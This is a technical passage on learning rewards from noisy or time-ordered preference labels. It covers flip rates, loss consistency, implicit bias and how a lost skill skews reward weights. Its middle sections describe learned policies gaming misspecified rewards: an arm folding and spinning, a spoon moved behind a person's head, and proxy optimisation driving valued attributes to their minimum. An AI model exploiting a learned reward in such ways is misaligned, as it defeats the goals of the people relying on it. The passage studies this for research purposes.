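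*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a related result without assuming elliptical features. If flips become rarer as the gap grows, the probability that the label favours B still rises with the gap in B's favour. When the gap is a weighted sum of features, that probability is still a function of the same sum, so an algorithm that estimates both the function and the weights can learn from the noisy labels. An ordinary ranking loss assumes the function is logistic instead of estimating it, so it needs the assumption of elliptical features.

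Features in real data rarely have an exactly elliptical distribution. A crash that occurs in one attempt out of fifty is far from elliptical, because the difference in crashes is zero for most pairs. In *Slicing Regression*, Duan and Li (1991) bounded the error in direction for a related method and showed that it is small when the distribution is nearly elliptical. This result is encouraging for smoothly varying features, but it doesn't directly bound the error of a logistic fit.

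A learner's fluctuations meet the first of Li and Duan's conditions only in a special case. Suppose each feature changes by a fixed average amount per checkpoint, and single attempts vary around that trend with normally distributed fluctuations that are independent across features. The weights learned from the timestamps are then proportional to each feature's progress divided by its variance. If the robot gains 0.2 forward seconds and loses 0.4 spilling seconds per checkpoint, and both fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1, the learned weights have the ratio 1 to −2, which is correct. If the standard deviation of spilling is 2 instead, the ratio becomes 1 to −0.5.

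The learned reward undervalues a steady hand by a factor of four. Recording more attempts at each checkpoint makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. The reward's direction is right only if the learner's progress is spread across the features in the same way as the part of its fluctuation that affects the return.

### When the scale affects the policy

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by that constant, so the best policy stays the same. If a separate penalty is added, such as the one for joint strain that Brown and colleagues use, scaling the learned reward can change which policy is best. Halving the learned reward, for example, doubles the penalty's weight relative to it. T-REX prevents this by normalising the learned reward before adding the penalty.

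With language models, the usual penalty is for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. As Chowdhury and colleagues set out, the best policy under such a penalty chooses answer a to prompt s with probability proportional to

π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / β),

where π_ref is the reference policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Only the ratio of r to β affects the result, so halving the reward has exactly the same effect as doubling the penalty.

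Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, the better one is worth 2 points more, and β is 1. The trained policy then chooses the better answer 88 per cent of the time. If a flip rate of 15 per cent reduces the gap to 1.19, the policy chooses it 77 per cent of the time. At that flip rate, it can't choose the better answer more than 85 per cent of the time, however large the true gap is. Lowering β could make up for an overall loss of scale, but it wouldn't undo the extra compression of large gaps.

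Chowdhury and colleagues tested a high flip rate by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. They flipped each of 10,000 comparison labels with probability 0.4. A policy trained with PPO on the resulting reward averaged a sentiment score of 0.78, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. The standard deviation was 0.41, about what it would be if 78 per cent of the reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0, so the policy probably wrote a clearly negative review about one time in five.

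This result has two possible explanations. A flip rate of 40 per cent shrinks small reward gaps to a fifth of their size, and a reward that weak may not have overcome the penalty for leaving the reference model. Or the learned reward may include some wrong preferences, because 10,000 labels were too few for so many errors to average out.

### The cost in data

We can code a label as +1 when it favours the better attempt and −1 when it doesn't. Random flips at rate e then multiply the average label by 1 − 2e. When the pairs are close, the scatter of single labels around the average stays about the same. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the observer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to see the same effect as clearly. That is about twice as many at a flip rate of 15 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

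Suppose the judge prefers one kind of attempt to another 55 per cent of the time. The observer needs 400 labels for the expected majority to lie two standard deviations above an even split. With a flip rate of 15 per cent, the majority shrinks to 53.5 per cent and the observer needs about 820 labels. With a flip rate of 40 per cent, it shrinks to 51 per cent and the observer needs 10,000.

Chowdhury and colleagues obtain the same factor for their own method, which corrects the loss for a known flip rate. The factor also appears in a classical bound for learning to classify from randomly flipped labels, which *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses as a baseline. Asking several workers to label each item and taking the majority vote doesn't reduce the total number of labels needed, because the number of workers per item grows by the same factor. *Optimal Quantum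 Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound that contains the factor and holds even for learners with access to quantum data, so better algorithms can't eliminate it in general.

### Copies of the same label

These calculations assume that each label is drawn independently, but T-REX takes the labels for its 5,000 pairs of segments from a single ordering of the trajectories. With 12 trajectories, it uses each of the 66 original labels about 76 times, so if a label puts two trajectories in the wrong order, all of its copies repeat that error. Brown and colleagues used between 9 and 40 trajectories in their locomotion tests, so each label appeared about 139 times with 9 trajectories and about 6 times with 40.

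Sampling more segments shows the network more states, but it doesn't average out the flips. With 5,000 independent labels and a flip rate of 15 per cent, the share of wrong labels would almost certainly fall between 14 and 16 per cent. With 66, it could easily be 6 or 24 per cent. Brown and colleagues trained each of their five networks on a different random sample of segments, but all five samples came from the same ranking. Averaging the networks therefore reduces the effect of differences between samples but doesn't correct errors in the ranking.

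A single ordering is also always consistent, even when it is wrong. If the timestamps rank A below B and B below C, they also rank A below C, even when the true order is the reverse. A network flexible enough to reproduce a wrong ordering can therefore keep increasing the scale of its reward as if there were no errors. Compression requires labels that conflict in ways the reward function can't fit. Such conflicts might arise when several learners make similar attempts in different orders, or when similar segments have opposite labels.

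In a small dataset, random errors shift the reward in a direction that differs from one dataset to the next. For example, the network may learn to reward a flickering lamp because the lamp happened to flicker in the attempts that the ordering placed too high. The compression that the formula predicts appears only in the average over many independent orderings.

Collecting more distinct comparisons reduces the effect of random swaps, even if each label stays fixed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 comparisons, with each label drawn once from the Bradley-Terry model; 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the error-free ones. The relationship predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though the fit was slightly looser than without noise. The paper suggests that this is because the noise needs still more comparisons to average out.

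### When random flips reverse an order

Random flips can cause errors even with unlimited data. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2010), Long and Servedio considered a broad class of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. For any loss in the class and any flip rate between 0 and ½, they constructed four examples that a linear function classifies perfectly. With labels flipped at that rate, the linear function with the smallest expected loss gets two of the four wrong.

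Their construction carries over to comparisons between attempts. Suppose the true reward counts only the robot's steps towards the table, and the recordings also show how bright the room was, which is irrelevant. The observer has four comparisons, and in each of them the better attempt is the one with more steps:

| Comparison | Extra steps in the better attempt | Difference in brightness |
|---|---|---|
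| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +5 |

With correct labels, a reward for steps alone ranks all four comparisons correctly. At a flip rate of 15 per cent, the reward with the smallest expected logistic loss gives 0.106 points per step and 0.153 per unit of brightness. This reward gets comparisons 2 and 3 backwards, scoring the better attempt 0.047 points below the worse one in each (0.106 − 0.153 = −0.047).

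The problem comes from the first comparison, where a reward of one point per step would predict a gap of 20 and each flipped label would add about 20 to the loss. The best fit keeps that gap down to 2.1, so a one-step lead is worth only 0.1. In each of the other comparisons, a gap of 1.73 would match how often the better attempt is labelled as better, and a gap that large can only come from brightness. The five-unit brightness difference in comparison 4 then outweighs the one-unit differences in comparisons 2 and 3.

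Li and Duan's theorem doesn't apply here because the average difference in brightness isn't proportional to the gap in steps. It is 1 when the gap is one step and 0 when the gap is 20. Limiting the size of the weights or stopping training early doesn't always solve the problem. Long and Servedio constructed examples in which each fails.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear model rather than the convex loss. They show that richer models, such as decision trees, learn the best possible predictor on Long and Servedio's data at any flip rate below ½. Such a model can predict a gap of 1.73 for all four examples, whereas a linear model has to predict a gap twenty times as large for 20 steps as for one. Long and Servedio had similarly noted that an unrestricted function can give all errors the same loss.

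This is only partly reassuring for T-REX, which uses neural networks. A network that scores states can give two trajectories almost any returns, but the gaps it predicts between neighbouring attempts must still add up to the gap between the first and last, so it can't assign a gap of 1.73 to every pair in an ordering of three or more attempts. The mixture of one very large gap and several small ones is also not unusual, since a learner's first and last attempts typically differ far more than neighbouring ones do.

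Flips can also make the loss unreliable for comparing trained reward functions. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, shows that under random flips the logistic loss can be lower for a random scorer than for a perfect one if the perfect one has a large enough scale. At a flip rate of 15 per cent, a reward that correctly predicts a gap of 20 has an average loss of 3.0 on that pair, while the all-zero reward has a loss of 0.69. The correct reward has the higher loss whenever its predicted gap exceeds about 4.6. Symmetric losses, whose values for a label and its opposite add up to a constant, avoid this problem. An observer who uses the logistic loss should put the candidates on a common scale before comparing them on noisy labels.

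## What a regression in one skill does to the reward

Random swaps mostly preserve the ratios between the reward's weights, but errors from a lost skill change them, because in every wrongly labelled pair the attempt labelled better is worse in that skill. Suppose the true reward adds the levels of two skills, A and B, with equal weight. In the cup task, these could be speed and steadiness. The reward gap between two attempts is then a + b, where a and b are the differences in A and B.

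### Labels that count one skill backwards

Suppose a and b are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution across pairs. In a share q of the comparisons, the label follows the sign of a − b instead of a + b, as if B counted negatively. An observer could get such data by pooling timestamps from many learners, some of whom get worse at B as they get better at A.

The easiest loss to analyse is the linear loss, which is minus the predicted gap in favour of the labelled winner. (A penalty on large weights keeps the minimum finite.) The weights that minimise it are proportional to the labelled winner's average lead in each skill. With correct labels, the winner leads by 0.56 on average in both skills. When B counts negatively, the winner leads by 0.56 in A and trails by 0.56 in B. Mixing the two kinds of label gives

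(w_A, w_B) ∝ (1 − q)·(1, 1) + q·(1, −1) = (1, 1 − 2q).

The share of wrong labels is q/2. The signs of a + b and a − b differ only when the attempts differ more in B than in A, which happens in half of the pairs. In the other half, the difference in A determines the sign, so the label is correct either way.

| Share q | Wrong labels | Weight of B relative to A | New pairs that the fitted reward orders correctly |
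|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 30% | −0.2 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 40% | −0.6 | 58% |

At q = 0.6, 30 per cent of the labels are wrong and the fitted reward penalises B. If uniform random error had made the same 30 per cent of labels wrong, both weights would shrink to 0.4 of their size and their ratio would stay 1:1. With unlimited data, the reward fitted under random error would order every new pair correctly.

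Testing the fitted reward on more timestamps from the same learners wouldn't expose the problem. At q = 0.6, the fitted reward agrees with 76 per cent of new labels and the true reward with only 70 per cent, so an observer who picks the reward with the better test score will choose the fitted reward over the true one.

The logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model behaves the same way. At q = 0.5, reversing the sign of every difference in B leaves the data unchanged, so B's fitted weight must equal its own negative and is therefore zero. Above q = 0.5, the weight is negative. For normally distributed differences, the ratio of the fitted weights also matches that of the linear loss. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the labelled winner's average lead in each skill must equal the average lead the model predicts, and for independent standard normal differences the predicted leads are proportional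 to the weights. Li and Duan's theorem doesn't guarantee the direction of the fitted weights here, because the labels no longer depend on the true reward gap alone.

### A history with no wrong labels

A single learner's history can distort the reward even if every label is correct. Take one attempt at each of four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Skill A | Skill B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
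| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

B peaks at the second checkpoint and then declines, but A improves faster than B declines, so the total always rises. Time-based ordering gets all six pairs right.

If A has a weight of 1, any weight for B between −1/3 and 2 agrees with all six labels. That range includes the true weight of 1, but also zero and some negative values, so the labels alone don't determine B's weight. The learned weight also depends on how the observer fits the reward. With the logistic loss and long enough training, the fit approaches the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the weight vector of a given length that makes the smallest predicted gap as large as possible. For this history, that solution weights A and B in the ratio 4:1.

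| Pair | Gain in A | Gain in B | True gap | Gap with weights 4/7 and 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest gap in the last column is 1. If the weights were equal and scaled to the same length, each would be 0.42, and the smallest gap would also be 0.42, between neighbouring checkpoints after the peak. Shifting weight from B to A widens those gaps and narrows the gap between the first two checkpoints. The smallest gap is largest when the two sizes are equal.

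### Why the logistic loss ends up there

Because the labels don't conflict, scaling up the reward always lowers the loss, as the previous section explained, so the weights keep growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out the direction of that growth in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. For a pair with a large predicted gap g, the logistic loss pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−g). If the weights in the example have grown until the smallest gap is 5, the gap between the first and last checkpoints is 15, and the pull from that pair is weaker than the pull from a pair with the smallest gap by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Nearly all further growth therefore comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps. After many steps, the weight vector is a positive combination of the differences in those pairs alone. Here, 11 parts of (2, −1) and 6 parts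 of (1, 3) add up to (28, 7), which is again in the ratio 4:1.

The fit approaches the maximum-margin direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. A million steps would bring the fit only about twice as close as a thousand. Stopping early doesn't increase B's share of the weight in this example. When the weights start at zero, all six pairs count equally in the first step, so the step is proportional to the sum of their differences, (17, 2). This gives B an even smaller share than it has in the end.

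The theorem applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features and is fitted by plain gradient descent. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extend it to linear networks of any depth and to a large family of losses that fall off faster than any power of the gap. They also show that it fails for losses that fall off more slowly. T-REX, however, uses nonlinear networks and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers lead to different solutions. The theorem therefore does not predict a 4:1 ratio for T-REX. In T-REX too, though, correct labels can leave the weight of B open, and the training method then determines it.

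### The start of the recording

If the observer starts recording at the second checkpoint, three pairs remain. Their differences are (2, −1), (4, −2) and (2, −1), which all lie on one line. Every later attempt is better at A and worse at B, so gradient descent from zero weights gives the two skills weights in the ratio 2:−1 from the first step on. The learned reward therefore penalises B, even though B is worth as much as A and all three labels are correct.

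How strongly the learned reward penalises B depends on the units. If the observer records B on a scale with twice as many points, the maximum-margin ratio becomes 1:−2 in the original units. The weight on B stays negative in any units because the observer never sees B improve.

Now suppose the regression is severe enough to flip labels, with the last attempt at (5, −2) instead of (5, 1). Its total is 3, below the totals of 4 and 5 at the second and third checkpoints, so two of the six labels are wrong. If A has a weight of 1, any weight for B between −1/3 and 1/2 fits all six labels, and the maximum-margin ratio from all four checkpoints is 7:1. B keeps a small positive weight, but only if training runs long enough, because the first step is in the direction (17, −7) and makes B's weight negative. B's weight also stays negative under a penalty on squared weights that holds A's weight below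 about 0.8.

In this example, two wrong labels out of six change the ratio from 4:1 to 7:1. Leaving out the first checkpoint, with every label correct, changes it from 4:1 to 2:−1, because that checkpoint provides the only comparisons in which the later attempt is better at B.

### Correct labels that mislead

A regression in one skill can distort the reward in two ways. If it makes later attempts worse overall, the timestamps produce wrong labels (flips), and removing those could help. If later attempts still improve overall, the labels are correct, but the preferred attempts show less of B. There are then no wrong labels to remove, and a perfect human judge would order the attempts the same way the timestamps do.

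*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion and compares it with a known problem in CoinRun, a video game. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so an agent can learn to run right instead of going for the coin, and the two behaviors look the same during training.

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argue similarly that training a language model on preferences makes it give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even if no label is wrong and the data are unlimited. Their argument builds on Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, which analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the logistic loss to a language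 model's own probabilities instead of fitting a separate reward first. The paper identifies two ways a feature can gain undeserved weight. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or differences in the feature may correlate with differences in something that matters. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove them.

The claim about unlimited data needs a qualification. If a judge's answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the true weights, the logistic loss would recover those weights given enough comparisons, even if the features were strongly correlated. The judge would sometimes choose the worse attempt, and how often it did so would reveal each skill's weight. Timestamps from the four-checkpoint learner lack this information because the better attempt wins every time.

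Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a close relative of time-based ordering. Two language models of different sizes answer the same prompts, and the larger model's answer automatically counts as better. If a feature appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's answers and p₂ of the smaller model's, anyone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

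½ + ½·|p₁ − p₂|.

The two models could be an early and a late checkpoint of the cup robot. If the robot spills in the final second of 60 per cent of its late attempts and 20 per cent of its early ones, spilling alone predicts the timestamp order 70 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't fall as the number of attempts grows. Curci and colleagues add that even when differences cancel across all prompts, they can still be large for one type of prompt, where a flexible model can exploit them.

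Training a small language model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on its original comparison data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When the training data instead used answers to the same prompts from single pairs of models, ranked by model size, the score fell by 0.14 points on average. The original data came from many models and a language model judged it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of judging. But drawing answers from more models, still ranked by size alone, recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models tested. The larger model doesn't always give the better answer, so flips may also have caused some of the damage.

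### From a skewed reward to a policy

A reward with the wrong ratio matters only when a policy has to give up one skill for the other. Imagine that the robot has 100 hours of practice to divide between A and B, and that its level in each skill is the square root of the hours it spends on it. Training on each of the fitted rewards then gives:

| Weights A:B | Hours on A | Hours on B | Level of A | Level of B | True total |
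|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 4:1 | 94 | 6 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| 7:1 | 98 | 2 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 2:−1 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With diminishing returns like these, the robot divides its hours in the ratio of the squared weights, so if the reward values A four times as highly as B, the robot practises A sixteen times as much. When the weights on A and B are in the ratio 2:−1, it does not practise B at all. If the robot could also lower B without losing reward elsewhere, for instance by tipping the cup on purpose, doing so would increase its learned reward. This would be worse than neglecting B, and the learner never lowered B on purpose while the observer watched.

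Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the learned or specified reward omits an attribute that people value, which corresponds to q = 0.5 in the first example. In their model, a state of the world has several attributes, and a human values more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a resource constraint limits how high they can all be at once. A robot improves a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes. They prove in their first theorem that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy rewards.

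Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. If the proxy is the sum of these two and no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation ends with 7.1 of each and nothing of the others, for a total of 14.1. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and as it optimises the proxy, the true total rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes the proxy could contain.

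An omitted attribute at its minimum needn't be a disaster. If an hour of practice always added the same amount to either skill, a robot that dropped B would gain as much in A as it lost in B. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage. If, for every amount of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much to the human is closed and bounded, then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. With constant returns, the set isn't bounded, because ever more of A can make up for ever less of B.

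These theorems don't cover a 4:1 ratio, because B still has some weight and the robot will stop sacrificing it at some point. They do suggest stopping the optimisation early, while the true total is still rising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimises.

Small errors in a reward can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal with a very large reward through an intermediate state, but going on to the goal commits it to a long time in an ordinary state. The paper shows that if the learned reward assigns the intermediate state even a small part of the goal's reward, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. A learner who is getting better at reaching a goal will also reach the intermediate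 state more often, so a reward learned from timestamps could easily contain this error.

### Accurate rankings and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct experimental evidence. It uses three simulated tasks with known rewards. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and, as in D-REX, added random actions to get attempts of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label pairs of attempts. The largest dataset had 324 attempts, which make 52,326 pairs.

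Tien and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers to learn a reward from these pairs. They tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new attempts and then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

| Task | New pairs ordered correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
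| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed because of the learned reward, not a lack of training. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the failing policy an average return of 45 and the successful one 3.4, but their returns under the true reward were −43 and −5.6. The failing policy had found behaviour that scored very well under the learned reward but had little to do with the task.

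In Reacher, that behaviour was to fold the arm and spin. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training attempts, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the policy could spin the arm much faster than anything in the training data. In Feeding, nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. An observer who never sees the spoon go past the mouth is in a similar position to one who never sees B improve.

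Increasing the dataset from 780 to 52,326 pairs of the same kind raised success in Feeding from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent, but only from 4.0 to 10.0 per cent in Reacher and from 0 to 1.3 per cent in Itch Scratching. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was wrong with the smallest dataset but roughly right with the larger ones.

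Tien and colleagues also withheld relevant information from the reward network. When the network had no information about what happened to the food in Feeding, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents. It succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent when the network had all the relevant information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without information about the food, so the task itself didn't require that information.

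Swapping each label with probability 0.1 lowered the policies' performance further, although the learned rewards still did well on test pairs. Labels from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model also lowered performance considerably, even though under 3 per cent of them were wrong. The drop was larger when the network could see irrelevant features. So with limited data, even random errors can do more than compress the reward's scale.

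The experiments show that a reward can order almost every ordinary attempt correctly and still have weights that ruin the policy. They don't measure how much damage a regression does, because none of these datasets came from a learner who lost a skill.

### Pairs that restore the weight

One could argue that the fault lies in the data's lack of variety and that better data would correct it. The four-checkpoint example supports this. Adding one correctly labelled pair of attempts that are equal in A and differ by one point in B changes the maximum-margin ratio from 4:1 to 1:1, the true ratio. If the observer had started at the second checkpoint, the same pair would change the ratio from 2:−1 to 1:1.

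Getting exactly the right ratio is partly luck. If the new attempts differ by two points in B, the ratio from all four checkpoints is 3:2. If they differ by half a point, it is 3:4, which overvalues B. A closer pair has more influence because the fit needs a larger weight on B to separate it. The pair guarantees only that B's weight is positive, and it can't undo flips. In the history that ends at (5, −2), adding the one-point pair changes the ratio from 7:1 to 5:2, because the fit still has to match the two wrong labels.

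*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs of this kind for language models. Its method rewrites an answer so that one relevant quality gets better or worse and the others stay the same.

A judge could also supply a tie between two attempts, one a point better at A and the other a point better at B. The observer enters the tie twice, once with each attempt as the winner. As the weights grow, any difference between the two weights makes the loss on one of the copies grow too, so in the first history their ratio approaches 1:1, however far apart the tied attempts are. But to call the attempts equal, the judge must already know how A trades off against B, which is what the observer wanted to learn.

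Thornley and colleagues also propose adding ties as a remedy, in their case between answers that differ only in something irrelevant. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that some ties have much more effect than others. A tie has no effect if the model already rates both answers equally. Under the paper's assumptions, an observer who can see only the predicted gaps between ratings does best to choose the ties with the largest gaps. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every pair that differs only in style against the prevailing style, so that the average difference in style between winners and losers is zero when training starts. It acknowledges that style can still gain weight through its correlation with content.

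Adding labelled attempts is not enough if they don't separate the features that the reward confuses. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten attempts from the latest policy, labelled them against one another and against the old attempts, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still did very well on test pairs, but the policy still performed poorly. Removing the irrelevant features from the network's input helped in Reacher, and adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully helped in Itch Scratching. Both changes require someone who knows what matters in the task.

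Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a related theoretical remedy. If the human regularly changes which attributes the proxy contains, based on what the robot has neglected, optimisation can raise the true value even though every proxy is incomplete. For time-based ordering, someone has to notice the decline in B and supply a comparison in its favour. The learner's timestamps after the peak cannot provide this correction, because they are the same whether the learner lost the skill or no longer wanted it.

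## When ranking losses still recover the right order

Random swaps mostly preserve the order of a learned reward, but a lost skill can change it. Timestamps often contain both kinds of error, so an observer needs to know which losses work despite each kind. A loss is *consistent* if the reward that minimises it, given unlimited data, puts the attempts in the true order despite the errors. Consistency depends on how flip rates vary between pairs, and on the fact that every reward function must assign each attempt a single number.

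### One pair at a time

Suppose first that the observer wants only a classifier that takes two attempts and names the better one. Such a classifier can treat every pair separately, and nothing stops it from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the earlier notation, T is the probability that an error-free judge prefers B to A, N is the flip rate of the pair and P is the probability that the label favours B. The formula for P then rearranges to

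P − ½ = (1 − 2N)·(T − ½).

As long as the flip rate N is below ½, the factor 1 − 2N is positive and the majority of labels still gives the right order. Menon and colleagues conclude that the best unrestricted classifier is the same with and without the errors. The flip rate may vary in any way from pair to pair within that limit, so the result also covers systematic error.

They also bound the regret of a classifier that isn't quite the best. Regret is the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. If r is the largest flip rate of any pair, the regret on error-free labels is at most 1/(1 − 2r) times the regret on the noisy labels. That factor is 1.4 when r is 0.15 and 5 when r is 0.4. A single rare kind of pair with a flip rate of 0.49 raises it to 50. A second bound depends less on the worst pair and more on the average of 1/(1 − 2N), where N is each pair's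 flip rate, but it shrinks more slowly as the classifier improves.

Random label flips change every preference rate except 50 per cent. If an error-free judge prefers B 90 per cent of the time and the flip rate is 0.4, B gets 58 per cent of the labels. B would get the same share with no flips if the judge preferred it only 58 per cent of the time. The size of a majority therefore no longer shows how strong the preference was, although a reward model relies on that size.

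Since one learner's timestamps label each pair only once, majorities exist only across many learners who make comparable attempts.

### Win totals decide the fitted order

Suppose the reward model can give each attempt i any reward rᵢ. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of labels that rank i above j, and mᵢⱼ the number of times the observer compares the two. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write out the likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model for arbitrary numbers of comparisons. Setting its derivative with respect to rᵢ to zero gives

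Σⱼ mᵢⱼ·pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ·σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The left side is the number of comparisons that attempt i won, and the right side is the number the fitted model predicts. If the observer compares all pairs equally often, the m's cancel and the left side becomes attempt i's win total, Σⱼ pᵢⱼ.

If rᵢ > rₖ for two attempts i and k, the model predicts more wins for i than for k against any third attempt, and predicts that i wins more than half the time when the two are compared. So i has the higher predicted win total. Because predicted and actual totals are equal, the fitted rewards have the same order as the win totals. This holds wherever the labels came from. With equal sampling, the logistic loss is therefore consistent whenever the errors leave the order of the win totals unchanged.

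Uniform random error leaves the order unchanged. Flipping comparisons among n attempts at rate e turns a win total W into e(n − 1) + (1 − 2e)W on average, which rises with W as long as e is below ½. With a single learner's ordering, the win totals are the ranks in that ordering, so the fit reproduces it, including its mistakes.

(The equations have a finite solution only if every attempt can be reached from every other by steps from a winner to an attempt it has beaten at least once. Han and colleagues credit this condition to Ford, who published it in 1957.)

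An observer can also skip the Bradley-Terry model and just count wins. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) shows that counting recovers the order of the win totals without any assumptions about the probabilities. If each pair is compared c times, counting succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/n¹³ when neighbouring win totals, divided by n, differ by at least 8√(log n / (nc)). No method can improve on this threshold except in the constant. Uniform flips shrink the differences by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the number of comparisons has to grow by the earlier factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The guarantee covers only the order of the win totals, so if that order is wrong, more data makes the observer more certain of a wrong ranking.

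### A hundred robots and three attempts

In a hypothetical example, a hundred robots learn the cup task, and each makes the same three attempts, but in different orders. Attempt A is fast and steady, B is slow and steady, and C is fast but spills most of the water. The true order from best to worst is A, B, C. Sixty robots improve as expected, making C first, then B, then A. The other forty start with A, lose the skill, and then make C followed by B.

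Ordering each robot's attempts by time produces these labels:

| Pair | Flip rate | Labels for the better attempt | Fitted probability for the better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 40% | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 0% | 100% | 82% |

The majority orders all three pairs correctly, so an unrestricted classifier would too. The win totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The fitted rewards are about 1.24, 1.55 and 0, which wrongly places B above A. Adding more robots with the same mixture of histories would not correct this.

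Taken separately, the 60 per cent majorities imply a gap of 0.41 between A and each of the others, while B's perfect record against C implies an infinite gap. The fit can't match all of these gaps, and it puts B above A in order to widen the gap between B and C.

The average flip rate here is 26.7 per cent. If the flips were spread evenly over the three pairs, the win totals would be 1.47, 1 and 0.53, and the fitted rewards would be 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which is the right order. The forty robots make the fitted order wrong because their errors all involve A. If fewer than a third of the robots had lost the skill, A would still have had the highest win total, and fitting with the logistic loss would have recovered the right order.

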